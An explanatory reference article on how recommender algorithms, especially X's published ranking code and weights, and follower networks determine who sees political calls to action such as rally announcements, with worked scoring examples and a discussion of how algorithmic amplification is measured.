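# How Recommender Feeds and Follower Networks Shape the Visibility of Political Calls to Action

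## How a political post reaches people

A political post on social media reaches people partly through other users and partly through software. People follow the account that published the post, and some of them share it with their own followers. The software, called a recommender, predicts how each user will react to a post and uses those predictions to choose and order what that user sees. It can leave a post out of a follower's feed or show it to someone who has never heard of the account.

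A call to action is a post that asks its readers to do something political, such as attend a rally, join a march or register for tickets. Organisers have used social media to fill public squares for well over a decade, from Occupy to the Gen Z protests of 2025, as the campaigner Mehran Khalili wrote in *It's time for movements to rethink social media* (2026). Unlike political comment, a call has a date and usually a place. An essay on rent control loses little if someone reads it a week late, but the announcement of a Saturday rally is useless on Sunday, and of little use on Saturday morning to someone who has to work that day. A viewer in another country raises the view count without adding to the crowd.

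How quickly a recommender picks up new posts matters. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, told investors in its *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026) that over half of the recommended content in Instagram's main feed was less than a day old, more than double the proportion a year before. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) reports that the recommender code released in 2025 for X, formerly Twitter, filters out posts that are too old or that the user has already seen. An announcement published on Tuesday may well reach strangers by Wednesday, but organisers cannot count on the same post being shown again on Friday as a reminder.

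### Four routes to one announcement

Suppose a tenants' group with 3,000 followers posts this on a Tuesday evening: "Rent rally, Saturday, 2 p.m., Market Square."

The obvious audience for a political post is the account's followers. A chronological feed shows posts from followed accounts with the newest first, so followers can see the post if they open the app before later posts push it down. In a recommender feed, they see it only if the system selects it. Twitter said in 2023 that its recommender picked a handful of posts for each person's For You timeline from roughly 500 million published a day. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports that 76% of the active US users of X surveyed in 2023 were on For You, the default setting, and 24% were on the chronological feed. Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, is regularly asked why creators' posts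 don't reach all or even most of their followers, according to Engadget's *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now*.

Some followers will share the announcement. On X, a repost adds it to the timelines of the reposter's own followers, but a like does not, according to *The Significance of User Characteristics for Reposting Prediction on X* (2025). If those followers also repost it, they create a reshare cascade, a chain of views that can extend far beyond the original 3,000. Much sharing happens outside feeds, though. Instagram's share button sends a post privately to selected people or groups, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found in *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025) that Facebook and Instagram users now share mainly through private messages and post far less in public. Much of the rally's word of mouth may therefore spread through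 group chats, where outsiders cannot count it.

A feed can also recommend a post to people who have no personal link to its author. Each time a user opens For You on X, the system gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and the rest from accounts it finds through models of interests and past interactions. It scores the candidates by predicted engagement, filters them and mixes in advertisements, as *A Code-Level Audit of X* describes. A renter who often replies to posts about evictions could see the announcement this way without knowing anyone in the group. Instagram has a dedicated AI system for suggested posts, which Meta's *Instagram Feed Recommendations AI system* distinguishes from content from accounts the user is connected to. TikTok made recommendation its central feature from the start.

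People can also look for a post themselves. A neighbour who has seen a poster might type "rent rally" into the search bar or open the group's profile. A search term fairly tightly limits what the platform can show, whereas the platform has almost complete control over what it recommends, according to a Knight First Amendment Institute essay on recommendation algorithms. The essay adds that recommendation drives more engagement than search does, and that its share is growing.

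Within hours, these routes overlap. The renter who found the announcement through a recommendation may repost it, and her followers then see it as a reshare from a friend. It is hard to say whether the platform or its users supplied that second audience.

### What the numbers count

Views count how often a post was shown or played, while reach counts how many different people saw it. Someone who sees the same post every morning for a week adds seven views but only one person to its reach. The companion guide to Meta's *Widely Viewed Content Report* defines a view on Facebook as a post covering at least half of the screen for at least a quarter of a second, even if the post is a video that nobody watches. Meta also credits views of reshares to the original post, so the tenants' group's total would include views from the whole cascade.

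A quarter of a second is hardly long enough to take in a rally's date and place. A large number of views can also come from a small number of people. *Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure* (2026), a simulation study, measures both each creator's recommendation share (the fraction of all recommendations that go to that creator) and their unique reach (the fraction of users who see at least one of the creator's posts). A creator can have a high recommendation share but low unique reach if the recommender keeps showing their posts to the same enthusiasts. For a rally, unique reach is usually the better guide, although seeing a post again may remind someone to go.

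Engagement means recorded reactions such as likes, replies, shares and watch time. Platforms use it as their main gauge of interest because it is easy to measure, as the researcher Ziv Epstein explains in Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026). It is a crude gauge because a landlord's furious reply to the rent announcement and a tenant's reply promising a banner both count as engagement.

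A post can reach many people without getting them to attend an event or take any other action. In September 2025, Khalili made a short video asking people to sign a petition against Annalena Baerbock becoming president of the UN General Assembly. He estimated that at least a million people watched it on Instagram, TikTok and possibly other platforms. The petition had 49,000 signatures two months before the video, and the total barely changed during the week the video was popular. Khalili could not say why. The link may have been hard to find, or the video may have entertained people more than it persuaded them. This is one organiser's account of one video, but it shows that a call to action can get many views and little response.

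Calls that send people to another website to register face another difficulty on Facebook. Posts with an outside link made up only 1.1% of US feed views in the second quarter of 2026, according to Meta's *Widely Viewed Content Report* (2026). That figure alone does not show whether Facebook's ranking disfavours links or people post few of them.

A post is in-network if the viewer follows the account it comes from, and out-of-network otherwise. Meta calls these "connected" and "unconnected", and also counts friends and joined groups as connections. Reposts make the distinction less clear. If Amira follows Ben, and Ben reposts the tenants' group, Amira sees the group's post even though she doesn't follow the group. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), a study of Twitter before it became X, had this problem in its data. Its chronological feeds should have contained only followed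 accounts, but the logs included about 4,800 unfollowed accounts alongside 7,400 followed ones, because the data listed each retweet under its original author.

*Out-of-Network Attention Dynamics on Bluesky* (2026) examined 173 million interactions on Bluesky, a network whose default feed is chronological. It grouped reshares by followed accounts with posts by followed authors, and together they accounted for 74.5% of the interactions. If it had counted the reshares as out-of-network, the follow network would have looked less important, even though users saw the same posts.

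"Organic" causes more confusion than any of these terms, because people use it in three senses:

- **Unpaid.** For Meta, organic content is any post that is not an advertisement. A video that the recommender pushes to a million strangers is organic by this definition.
- **Spread by users.** The audience came through follows and shares, and the recommender did not supply it.
- **Not coordinated.** The people sharing the post did so of their own accord, with no campaign directing them.

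If the tenants' group buys no advertising but asks fifty members to repost at six o'clock, the post's reach is organic in the first sense, because it is unpaid, but not in the third, because it is coordinated. From here on, organic reach means the audience gained through follows, shares and direct visits. Payment and coordination are separate questions, and anyone who claims that a post's popularity was "not organic" needs to specify which of the three senses they mean.

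### How much of a feed comes from unfollowed accounts

Platforms do not report this in a common measure. Meta publishes shares of views for Facebook in the United States. For Instagram and TikTok, Meta's antitrust trial revealed figures for time spent. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) summarises the design X published in 2023, which gives only the make-up of the pool of posts that the ranking draws from.

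| Platform and date | What the figure measures | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, US, April to June 2026 | Feed views of recommended posts from unconnected sources | 36.6% | Meta |
| Instagram, US, January 2025 | Time spent on Reels, short videos that come entirely from unconnected accounts | More than half | U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia |
| TikTok, trial testimony of April 2025 | Time spent on the For You feed | More than 70% | U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia |
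| X, March 2023 | Candidate posts for the For You feed from accounts the user does not follow | About half | *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* |

The Facebook figure is the most reliable. Friends, joined groups and followed public accounts supplied another 49.6% of views. The remaining 13.8% came from logging discrepancies and less common products such as Events, which might include a rally's event page. The recommended share has clearly grown a great deal, although Meta cautions that changes in its definitions make historical comparisons imperfect. The Cryptonomist reported from an earlier edition that the share was 10.7% in the last quarter of 2021. In July 2022 Mark Zuckerberg put suggested content at 15% of Facebook and Instagram feeds, according to Fortune (2022). The growth has not been perfectly steady, since the share was 39.0% in the first quarter of 2026.

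The court also found that Americans spent only 7% of their time on Instagram on content from friends. The other 93% can include posts from followed accounts that aren't friends, such as a tenants' group or a newspaper, so it doesn't measure recommendations from strangers. The finding about Reels is safer to use. The TikTok figure measures time on the For You feed, which can include accounts the viewer already follows. It shows that recommendation dominates the app, but not what share of viewing time comes from unfollowed accounts.

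The X figure is weaker still because it dates from 2023 and describes the roughly 1,500 candidate posts that the system gathered each time a user requested the timeline. The system's ranking then chose from that pool, so the mix users saw could be quite different.

All these shares describe where posts came from, but a recommender feed also ranks posts from followed accounts. The 49.6% on Facebook therefore does not measure how much the follow network would deliver by itself.

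### What organisers do not control

A group's follower count overstates how many people are sure to see its posts. Instagram head Adam Mosseri wrote in June 2026, in a remark quoted by Engadget, that following had been a meaningful way for people to shape what they saw, but that "as recommendations took over the main feed that tool quietly stopped working". He said personal posts had moved to stories and private messages, and recommendations had filled the gap. Instagram still offers a separate feed of followed accounts, but users have to choose it.

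Platforms can also change their rules in the middle of a campaign. On July 13, 2026, X began showing users' posts more to their "mutuals", people who follow each other, according to Engadget's *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* (2026). The following month, Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, said that X had multiplied the weight of predicted replies by 15 when the post came from a friend, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). Bier said the change was meant to reduce posts that provoke angry replies, and his explanation did not mention political organisers. Still, a boost for mutuals would favour activists who all follow one another over a tenants' group that follows few of its 3,000 supporters back.

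Organisers could put their effort into email lists and group chats instead of social media, but a mailing list reaches only people who have already signed up. Khalili argues that the real organising has to happen off the platforms, but still regards social media as a place where movements can find people who have not yet joined.

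## What X's published code and other platforms' documents show

Outsiders can read much of the code behind X's recommender. For TikTok, Facebook and Instagram, they must rely mostly on the companies' own descriptions. However, X has released its code several times, and a number taken from one release may not apply to the next.

Twitter published the first version of the code on March 31, 2023, in the repository the-algorithm on the code-sharing site GitHub. Messing called it highly redacted and incomplete in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, but saw no sign that the published parts were inauthentic. The 2023 code still matters because researchers and campaigners based their analyses on it, as Amnesty International did in its work on the 2024 unrest in the United Kingdom.

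X overhauled that repository in September 2025. In January 2026 it opened a second one, x-algorithm, under the GitHub account xai-org, which is now the official repository for the For You code. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reports that Elon Musk, who owns X, promised to repeat the release every four weeks. By mid-May the repository's README, its introductory document, listed one update. The most informative release came on August 13, when X added the weights that its ranking system uses. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* quotes a TechCrunch story reporting that this made the codebase 10 to 15 times larger.

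| Release | Main contents | Ranking weights |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | First code for the For You feed | Reply 13.5, repost 1.0, like 0.5 |
| September 2025 | Rebuilt pipeline, with post labels from the language model Grok | 30 weights, all set to 0.0 |
| January 2026 | New repository and a new ranking model, Phoenix | Formula without working values |
| May 2026 | Version that outsiders can run, with a small trained model | Formula without working values |
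| August 2026 | Working configuration, filters and training code | Reply 5.0, repost 1.0, like 0.5 |

### How X assembles a feed

Suppose Amira, who follows Ben but not the tenants' group, opens For You on Wednesday morning. According to the May version of the README (X, 2026), the system first fetches her recent likes, replies and shares, along with the list of accounts she follows. It then gathers candidate posts from two main sources. Thunder keeps recent posts in memory and supplies those from accounts she follows. The second source, part of Phoenix, searches posts from accounts she doesn't follow. This second source turns Amira's history into a list of numbers, does the same for each post, and retrieves the posts whose numbers match hers best.

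The system then filters out old posts, posts Amira has already seen, duplicates, and anything from accounts she has blocked or muted. It also removes posts containing words she has muted, so if she once muted "rally" to avoid posts about motor racing, she won't see the announcement in For You.

Phoenix then predicts how likely Amira is to take various actions on each remaining post. The May README lists fifteen, from liking a post to reporting it. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted walk-through of the August code, counts about sixty predictions. Phoenix assesses each post separately, so the announcement's score doesn't depend on which other posts are in the batch. The system combines each post's predictions into a score, adjusts it and sorts the posts. According to the same walk-through, the system selects 50 posts and shows 35, using the extras to replace any that fail a last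 round of safety checks.

The August configuration contains many numbers that someone at X chose by hand, even though the README also claims that X has removed "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics" from the system. Some of these numbers matter a good deal to a tenants' group.

### Scoring the rent rally

The basic formula has kept the same form since 2023:

S = Σ w·p

Here p is the predicted probability that this viewer will take a particular action, and w is the weight X gives that action. The system multiplies each probability by its weight and adds the results to get the score, S.

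Take the rent rally announcement, with invented probabilities. The model predicts a 0.10 chance that a viewer will like it, a 0.04 chance of a repost and a 0.02 chance of a reply. With the 2023 weights, a follower's score for the post is:

(0.5 × 0.10) + (1.0 × 0.04) + (13.5 × 0.02) = 0.05 + 0.04 + 0.27 = 0.36

The system reduces the score for someone who doesn't follow the group. The default factor in the 2025 code is 0.75, and the August 2026 configuration has the same figure. If that factor applies here, the score for a non-follower is 0.27. This is a simplification because the 0.75 comes from later code than the weights, and a real model would make separate predictions for each viewer. A non-follower may well be less likely to reply than a member of the group.

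The August weights cut the value of a predicted reply from 13.5 to 5.0 and leave likes and reposts unchanged. The announcement now scores 0.19 for a follower and about 0.14 for a stranger. The change can alter how posts rank, but it doesn't mean the announcement loses half its audience, because replies to every other post have lost value too. A cheerful photograph from last year's rally, for example, might have a 0.24 chance of a like, 0.06 of a repost and 0.005 of a reply. The announcement would beat it by 0.36 to 0.25 under the 2023 weights but lose by 0.19 to 0.21 under the August weights.

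The August release covers many more actions. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, a report for the Russian technology site SecurityLab, gives the fullest list:

| Predicted action | Weight, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Copying the post's link | 20 |
| Replying, quoting, or sending the post by direct message | 5 each |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Sharing in the ordinary way | 2 |
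| Reposting | 1 |
| Liking | 0.5 |
| Clicking on the post | 0.4 |
| Clicking an outside link | 0.2 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
| Choosing "Not interested" | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

To share a post in a WhatsApp group, people copy its link. If the model predicts even a 0.01 chance that a user will copy the announcement's link, that adds 0.20 to the score, more than likes, reposts and replies together. Clicking through to an outside page, as an organiser collecting registrations wants people to do, has a hundredth of the weight of copying a link. The formula therefore favours posts that people share privately over posts that send them to a sign-up form.

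The weights in X's code apply to the predicted probability that a particular viewer will take an action. The average probability of a report is more than a thousand times lower than that of a like, so a report needs a large negative weight to make any difference. Social Media Today described the weights as points per action, and people worked out that one report would cancel 468 likes. Antipov reports that X added a note to the code on August 14 to correct this misunderstanding.

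The predicted chance of a report can still make a big difference for some viewers. If the model predicts a 0.001 chance that a landlord will report the rent rally announcement, the score drops by 0.234, to below zero. The landlord is then unlikely to see the announcement, while a tenant down the road may see it near the top. The formula therefore reduces reach among hostile viewers without anyone at X making a decision about the group.

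Opponents might try to bury the announcement by reporting it in large numbers. According to X's comments in the code, reports mainly affect recommendations to people who behave similarly, and they count for ranking only if the person saw the post in the home feed. If fifty people open the post from a link in a group chat and report it, their reports should have little effect on its score. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* adds that the reports could still affect moderation systems outside the ranking formula.

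### Friends, reposts and repeat posts

The July 2026 boost for mutuals changes the same sum. Nikita Bier spoke of multiplying the reply weight by 15, but according to the interpretation of the code in *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, X adds 15 to the normal weight of 5, which quadruples it. The boost applies only to original posts, not a mutual's reposts.

According to the same source, the factor of 0.75 applies to reposts and replies from followed accounts as well as to posts from strangers. If Ben reposts the announcement, its score for Amira is about 0.14, using the same invented probabilities as before. If he writes his own post about the rally, and he and Amira follow each other, the reply term rises to 0.40 and the total to 0.49. On this reading of the code, an organiser would do better to ask supporters to write their own posts than to repost, although a repost would still show the announcement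 to their followers on the chronological feed.

Posting repeatedly brings diminishing returns. When several posts by one author compete for places in a viewer's feed, the first keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5%, the third about 44%, and so on down to a floor of 25%. Three reminders posted on the same afternoon would therefore partly reduce one another's visibility.

X gives small accounts some help. The August code can lift one post per feed towards the fifteenth or sixteenth position if the post has had fewer than 1,000 views and its author has fewer than 1,000 followers. Antipov also reports a maximum post age of 24 hours and notes that some settings vary between experiments. The tenants' group, with 3,000 followers, is too big to qualify, but a new branch with 200 followers could.

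### The 48-hour limit

Political calls to action often need to circulate for longer than X's recommender allows. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, found a rule in the 2025 code that removes every post more than 48 hours old before the recommender scores it. It was one of the few rules they could read in full, because the limit is written in the code rather than in a hidden setting. An announcement posted at 7 p.m. on Tuesday would stop being recommended at 7 p.m. on Thursday, 43 hours before a Saturday rally at 2 p.m.

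It is less clear whether a single age limit still applies. Antipov reports that the August 2026 system also discards posts older than 48 hours, but *A Like Is Worth 0.5* found different age limits for different sources of candidates and calls a universal cutoff too broad a description. Bekavac and Mayer also found "evergreen" posts, which X selects to enter the candidate pool through extra routes, including some that cross national borders. These routes were off by default, and the posts still had to pass the 48-hour filter. The code did not show who selects the posts or how.

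### Paid accounts and hidden labels

Bekavac and Mayer found that in 2023 X's code multiplied the scores of authors who paid for a blue checkmark by 4 for their followers and by 2 for everyone else. The rent rally announcement scored 0.36 before those adjustments. If its author had subscribed, it would have scored 1.44 for a follower and 0.72 for a non-follower, before any separate reduction for out-of-network posts. Posts by verified authors could also reach non-followers even if nobody in the viewer's network had liked the post or followed the author, which was normally required.

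By the 2025 release, these multipliers were gone or remained only in code that no longer ran. Verification was still an input to the ranking model, which could learn to rank paying accounts higher or lower, or to give verification little weight. An outsider can't tell which from the code. So the claim that X gives subscribers a fourfold boost was correct for 2023, but the later code doesn't support it.

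X can also keep a post from reaching strangers without hiding it from followers. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* reports that X's visibility system, which runs separately from ranking, applies 26 extra checks when the viewer doesn't follow the author. One of them uses a spam detector that X has tuned to catch as much spam as possible, even though it makes more mistakes as a result. If it wrongly flags the rent announcement, the group's followers may still see and like the post while it stops reaching new viewers, which would look the same to the organiser as political suppression.

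Some of the labels concern politics. Antipov lists one for breaches of civic-integrity rules that can restrict a post to its author's own page. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes a filter for Brazil's 2026 elections that removes certain posts from recommendations, with the relevant law quoted beside it in the code. Both labels show that X can limit recommendations, so an organiser who suspects such a limit could be right, but neither shows that X favours a party. In August X began testing a page called Under the Hood, where eligible users can download summary figures on labels applied to their account and posts over the past month. These figures should help organisers tell a restriction from a lack of interest, although they may not identify the post concerned.

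### When likes make up for missing replies

A weighted sum lets one kind of reaction offset another. Under the 2023 weights, a post needed 27 more percentage points of predicted likes to offset losing one point of predicted replies. Under the August weights, it needs ten. In *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, Pan Li and Shuang Gao call this "engagement fungibility" and argue that it gives misinformation an advantage.

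One study of posts on X about the 2024 US election classes likes and reposts as fast reactions, because they take one click, and replies and quotes as slow ones, because they require some writing. Among posts with the same total engagement, replies made up 33.0% of the engagement with posts that linked to low-credibility websites, compared with 46.4% for posts that linked to high-credibility ones. Under a score that adds reactions together, posts linking to low-credibility websites can make up for having fewer replies with more likes and reposts.

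Li and Gao then rebuilt the 2023 algorithm in a simulation, fitted it to the election data and tried different scoring rules. Changing the weights did little to close the gap in exposure between low- and high-credibility posts, and sometimes widened it. A different kind of rule worked better, one that scales down a post's score unless the system predicts enough replies and quotes. It moved exposure away from low-credibility posts without reducing mainstream posts' exposure or total engagement. This difference between the two approaches held in 46 robustness checks.

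Li and Gao simulated the audience, judged credibility by the websites that posts linked to, and did not test calls to action. Still, the additive score probably suits a short announcement. "Rent rally, Saturday, 2 p.m., Market Square" gives supporters something to like and repost but not much to discuss, so the rule Li and Gao propose might hold it back along with misinformation. Their scheme also counts replies as slow reactions even when they aren't thoughtful, such as a furious answer from the landlord.

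### What an audit of the code could establish

Bekavac and Mayer's audit, published in November 2026, is the most careful attempt to find out how much the code reveals. They examined the 2025 repository, which runs to about 615,000 lines. They worked backwards from the finished timeline, tracing each decision to the model, data or setting behind it, and set aside code that the current For You feed never calls. The repository still contained 36 references to missing parameters in abandoned 2023 code, including filters against posts from "competitor" accounts, which a hasty reader could have mistaken for evidence of what X was doing in 2025.

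They sorted the remaining components into four classes. In the first, both the rule and its values are public, as with the 48-hour limit. In the second, the rule is public but X can set the values elsewhere, as with the 0.75 factor. In the third, the code only calls an outside service, as with the ranking model. In the fourth, only the component's name appears in the code.

The audit found 13 dead ends, places where running code depends on something X did not release. They include the ranking models, the instructions and definitions behind Grok's labels, the switches that turn components on and off, and the production values of the 30 ranking weights. All 30 weights had a default of 0.0, which would give every post on X a score of zero, including the one about the rent rally. The code allowed most of these weights to take any value between −10,000 and 10,000. It therefore showed that X could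 count a predicted reply, but not how much the reply mattered, if at all.

Grok could label a post's political inclination as left, right or neutral, and X could log how many posts of each kind it showed to each user. According to a comment in the code, the label was for metrics only and did not affect recommendations. Consistent with this, Bekavac and Mayer found no filter or ranking step in the release that used the label, but they could not check what services outside the release did with it. Someone who accuses X of boosting one side can cite the label's existence, but the available code is evidence against the claim that X used the label to do so.

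The August 2026 weights fill one of the largest gaps, though for the newer system, which Bekavac and Mayer did not examine. Outsiders now know w but still lack p, the predictions, which come from a model trained on what users do on X. For experiments, X supplied synthetic data and scaled-down configurations. An outsider can therefore run the code but cannot reproduce what Amira saw on Wednesday. Outsiders also cannot confirm that X's servers run the published code. In *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI doubted that releasing part of the code would settle accusations that X promotes Musk and like-minded accounts or restricts their critics.

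The weights also go out of date. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* noted that Twitter changed its published weights once soon after the 2023 release, and that platforms adjust such numbers often. In October 2026 Musk described new models that would better predict how long people look at a post and whether they read it to the end. X had not explained how much weight these predictions would get relative to other signals, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026). Anyone investigating a particular rally needs both the settings from that week and records of what people's feeds contained.

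### What TikTok and Meta say

TikTok and Meta have publicly described their recommenders, but in far less detail than X did in its August release. TikTok's *How TikTok recommends videos #ForYou*, from June 2020, lists three groups of signals: how a user interacts with videos, information about the video such as its captions and sounds, and device and account settings such as language and country. Watching a longer video to the end counts for more than being in the same country as its creator.

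TikTok says that neither an account's follower count nor its earlier successes are direct factors in recommendation, but that a video will probably get more views if its author has more followers, because more people are there to see it. Followers can still help a call to action on TikTok by supplying early viewers, whose reactions feed into later predictions. X's published code uses the follow relationship more explicitly, by reducing the scores of posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow.

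TikTok's ranking arithmetic may be similar to X's. In December 2021, Ben Smith of The New York Times described an internal TikTok document containing a simplified formula. It multiplied predictions for likes, comments, playing time and whether a user would play the video by a value for each, then added the results. TikTok did not publish the values. Its public description of its system also left out "heating", the internal name for a practice Forbes reported in January 2023, in which staff could push chosen videos to a set number of views. Even an accurate description of automatic ranking can therefore leave out a way that a platform gives posts an audience.

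Meta has been clearer about early testing. Instagram acknowledged in April 2024 that its ranking had given accounts with large followings more reach in recommendations than smaller creators. Under the new approach it announced, Instagram first shows an eligible video to a small audience it expects to enjoy it, whether or not they follow the account. It then shows the best performers to a wider audience, and the best of those to a wider one again. TikTok's 2020 explanation doesn't describe stages like these, although marketing guides often say TikTok first tests videos on a few hundred viewers.

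If a tenants' group posts a video on Instagram, its first viewers may include strangers whose reactions help determine whether many more people see it. This favours a video that immediately appeals to people outside the movement. It could limit the reach of one that mainly tells existing members where to meet, however useful they find it.

The models behind such decisions are likely to become harder to describe. Bekavac and Mayer quote an earnings call in which Mark Zuckerberg said Meta was working on merging large language models with the recommenders for Facebook, Instagram and Threads. They warn that even if a language model's instructions were fully disclosed, an auditor might not be able to reproduce its labels, because the model can give a different answer for the same post when run again.

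## Why follower reach and recommendation are hard to separate

Even with the platform's complete code, the tenants' group could not tell how much of its audience the platform supplied. If the renter who found the announcement through a recommendation reposts it and her brother sees the repost, he sees it through her, but he would not have seen it without the recommender.

### A model with two routes

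The model was created for this reference, and its numbers are invented. In it, a national tenants' federation announces a march in a post. The post gets *V*₀ views from followers who see it directly and from people who search for it or visit the federation's profile. On average, each view then leads to *r* more views through resharing and *a* more through recommendation.

Let V0 be 10,000, r be 0.3 and a be 0.5. The first 10,000 views lead to 3,000 more through reshares and 5,000 more through recommendations. Those 8,000 views lead to another 6,400, then 5,120, and so on. As long as r + a is below 1, each round is smaller than the last, and the total is:

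V = V0/(1 − r − a) = 10,000/0.2 = 50,000

Small changes have large effects when r + a is close to 1. If a rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the total doubles to 100,000. A modest change to a recommender's settings could therefore greatly change the audience size of a post that people are already sharing widely. When r + a is 1 or more, the formula no longer works, because the rounds stop shrinking. A real post would still stop spreading once it ran out of new viewers or the march was over.

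### "Delivered by" and "caused by"

The recommender delivered 25,000 of the 50,000 views, or 50%. Reshares delivered 15,000, and the other 10,000 were the initial direct views.

Without recommendation (a = 0), the post gets 10,000/0.7 = 14,286 views, a loss of 71%. This is more than the 50% of views that the recommender delivered, because many people who found the post through a recommendation then reshared it. If reshares are removed instead, the post gets 10,000/0.5 = 20,000 views, a loss of 60%.

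The two losses add up to 131%, because many views needed both routes:

| How the view came about | Views | Lost without recommendation? | Lost without reshares? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly | 10,000 | No | No |
| Through reshares only | 4,286 | No | Yes |
| Through recommendations only | 10,000 | Yes | No |
| Through a chain that included both | 25,714 | Yes | Yes |

More than half of all the views, including the brother's, belong in the last row. Each loss includes that whole row, so adding the losses counts it twice. Splitting the row evenly would credit the recommender with 22,857 views and reshares with 17,143. The figures would then add up, but they would not show what the federation would lose without either route.

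In this example, the platform delivered half the audience, yet the march would have lost 71% of its audience without recommendations. The first figure is based on the last step before each view, while the second compares the actual audience with the one the march would have had without recommendations. The two figures are equal only if nobody reshares the post. In general, the loss from removing recommendation is a/(1 − r), so it grows as people share more. If r were 0.45, the recommender would still deliver 50% of views, but removing it would reduce views by 91%. Two organisers could therefore see the same percentage on a platform's dashboard but depend on the recommender to very different degrees.

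The model leaves out a good deal. It holds r and a constant, although reactions affect the recommender's predictions. If losing reshares also reduced a to 0.4, the loss would be 67% rather than 60%. But some people who learned of the march through a recommendation would otherwise have heard about it from a friend, so the loss from removing recommendation might be less than 71%. Strangers may also reshare less than followers do.

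Even counting delivered views requires judgement. If Ben reposts the announcement and X's For You feed selects his repost for Amira, X could reasonably record her view as coming from a reshare or from a recommendation.

### What to compare the recommender with

The calculation above removed the recommended views. A real platform would fill those slots with other posts and might show the announcement to more or fewer of the federation's own followers, which would also change V0. To estimate the recommender's effect, a researcher has to choose what replaces the recommender.

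Kristian Lum and Tomo Lazovich examine that choice in *The Myth of "The Algorithm"* (2023), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They define algorithmic amplification as the extra reach that an algorithm gives some content compared with a neutral baseline, usually a chronological feed. The amplification ratio is the number of views under the recommender divided by the number under the chronological feed, and a ratio above 1 counts as amplification.

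A chronological feed takes people's follows as given. But platforms suggest accounts to follow, rank accounts in search results and show people posts by accounts they have never heard of. Gauthier and colleagues found in their experiment on X that some people then follow those accounts. A chronological baseline therefore includes some of the recommender's past influence on whom people follow.

Suppose two tenants' groups are equally appealing, but for years the recommender has shown one twice as often as the other. That group now has 6,000 followers and the other has 3,000. The recommender still gives the favoured group twice as many views, but so does the chronological feed. Both groups therefore have the same ratio of recommender views to chronological views, so comparing the feeds does not reveal the favouritism.

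Lum and Lazovich produced this result in a simulation. They created 100 accounts whose interests came from the same distribution, so no account deserved more attention than another. The recommender showed each user the posts closest to their interests but boosted an arbitrary set of accounts. Users had a 5% chance of following each account they were shown. After 50 rounds, Lum and Lazovich measured amplification over the next five.

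When the boost stayed constant throughout, the measured ratio showed no amplification, however large the boost was. If the earlier rounds had been unbiased, the same measurement would have shown that a strong boost gave the favoured accounts about four times as many views as the chronological feed.

They also tried a fixed boost in the first 50 rounds and different boosts afterwards. When the later boost was small, the ratio fell below 1, so accounts that the system still favoured appeared to be suppressed. Similarly, if a platform stops favouring one side of a political dispute, a comparison with the chronological feed can make the change look like a penalty, because that side still has the followers it gained earlier.

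Lum and Lazovich acknowledge that real users have different interests and do not follow accounts at random. They kept the simulation simple because only a very simple world has a neutral baseline that nobody would dispute. The simulation shows that the ratio can miss favouritism entirely, but it does not measure how much the ratio misses on X or Instagram.

### Is the whole platform "the algorithm"?

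Lum and Lazovich conclude that "the algorithm" is the entire system. Account suggestions, search, moderation, hand-written rules and users' own behaviour all affect what reaches the main feed, partly by changing whom people follow. Any baseline that keeps part of this system unchanged still reflects the system's past effects.

They may well be right about the history, but the conclusion makes some useful questions harder to ask. Suppose the federation wants to know what would happen to Saturday's march if X switched everyone to a chronological feed tonight. Today's follows are the right starting point, however people came to make them. The ratio measures the effect of ranking now, given those follows, so it cannot show that a platform has never favoured anyone. Lum and Lazovich do not dismiss such comparisons, and they call Twitter's 2021 study of politicians' posts the best example of measuring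 amplification on a real platform.

For some purposes, they would drop the baseline. If a post is harmful, they suggest counting how many people saw it, whether or not an algorithm gave it extra reach. If the worry is unfairness, they suggest measuring both how unequally views are spread across groups and how satisfied users are with what they see. Either approach would help a regulator, but the federation could not use it to work out how many of its 50,000 views were due to the recommender.

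The philosopher Seth Lazar also objects to treating the algorithm as separate from the rest of the platform. In *Communicative Justice and the Distribution of Attention* (2024), he points out that platforms amplify some voices through features that users control, including following, muting and blocking. The same reasoning applies to reposts. Someone with a million followers who shares the march can bring it more attention than a small change in ranking would, but they do so using a repost button that X built.

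If following and sharing amplify posts, then arguably so does everything else on a platform, and calling something amplification no longer distinguishes it. Lazar addresses this problem by separating passive from active amplification. Putting up a noticeboard outside a village shop gives every notice on it an audience, which he calls passive amplification. Amplification is active when the platform distributes particular posts to particular people, by answering searches or making recommendations. He would score active amplification from zero, for a post that the platform puts on nobody's shortlist, to one, for a post at the top of everyone's.

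This scale has the advantage of needing no chronological baseline, but it measures how hard the platform pushes a post, not how many views the push adds. A post at the top of the group's followers' feeds would score high even if all of them had already planned to visit the group's profile that day. Lazar's distinction therefore helps describe what a platform did, but estimating what difference it made still requires a comparison.

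### Liking a post so that others see it

Users can also try to steer the recommender. Supporters of a march might like, comment on or rewatch its announcement, hoping the system will show it to strangers. Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026), in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, surveyed 100 users of recommendation platforms and found that 32 had deliberately engaged with content, or avoided engaging with it, to influence other people's feeds. They also cite TikTok campaigns supporting Black creators and authors from marginalised groups.

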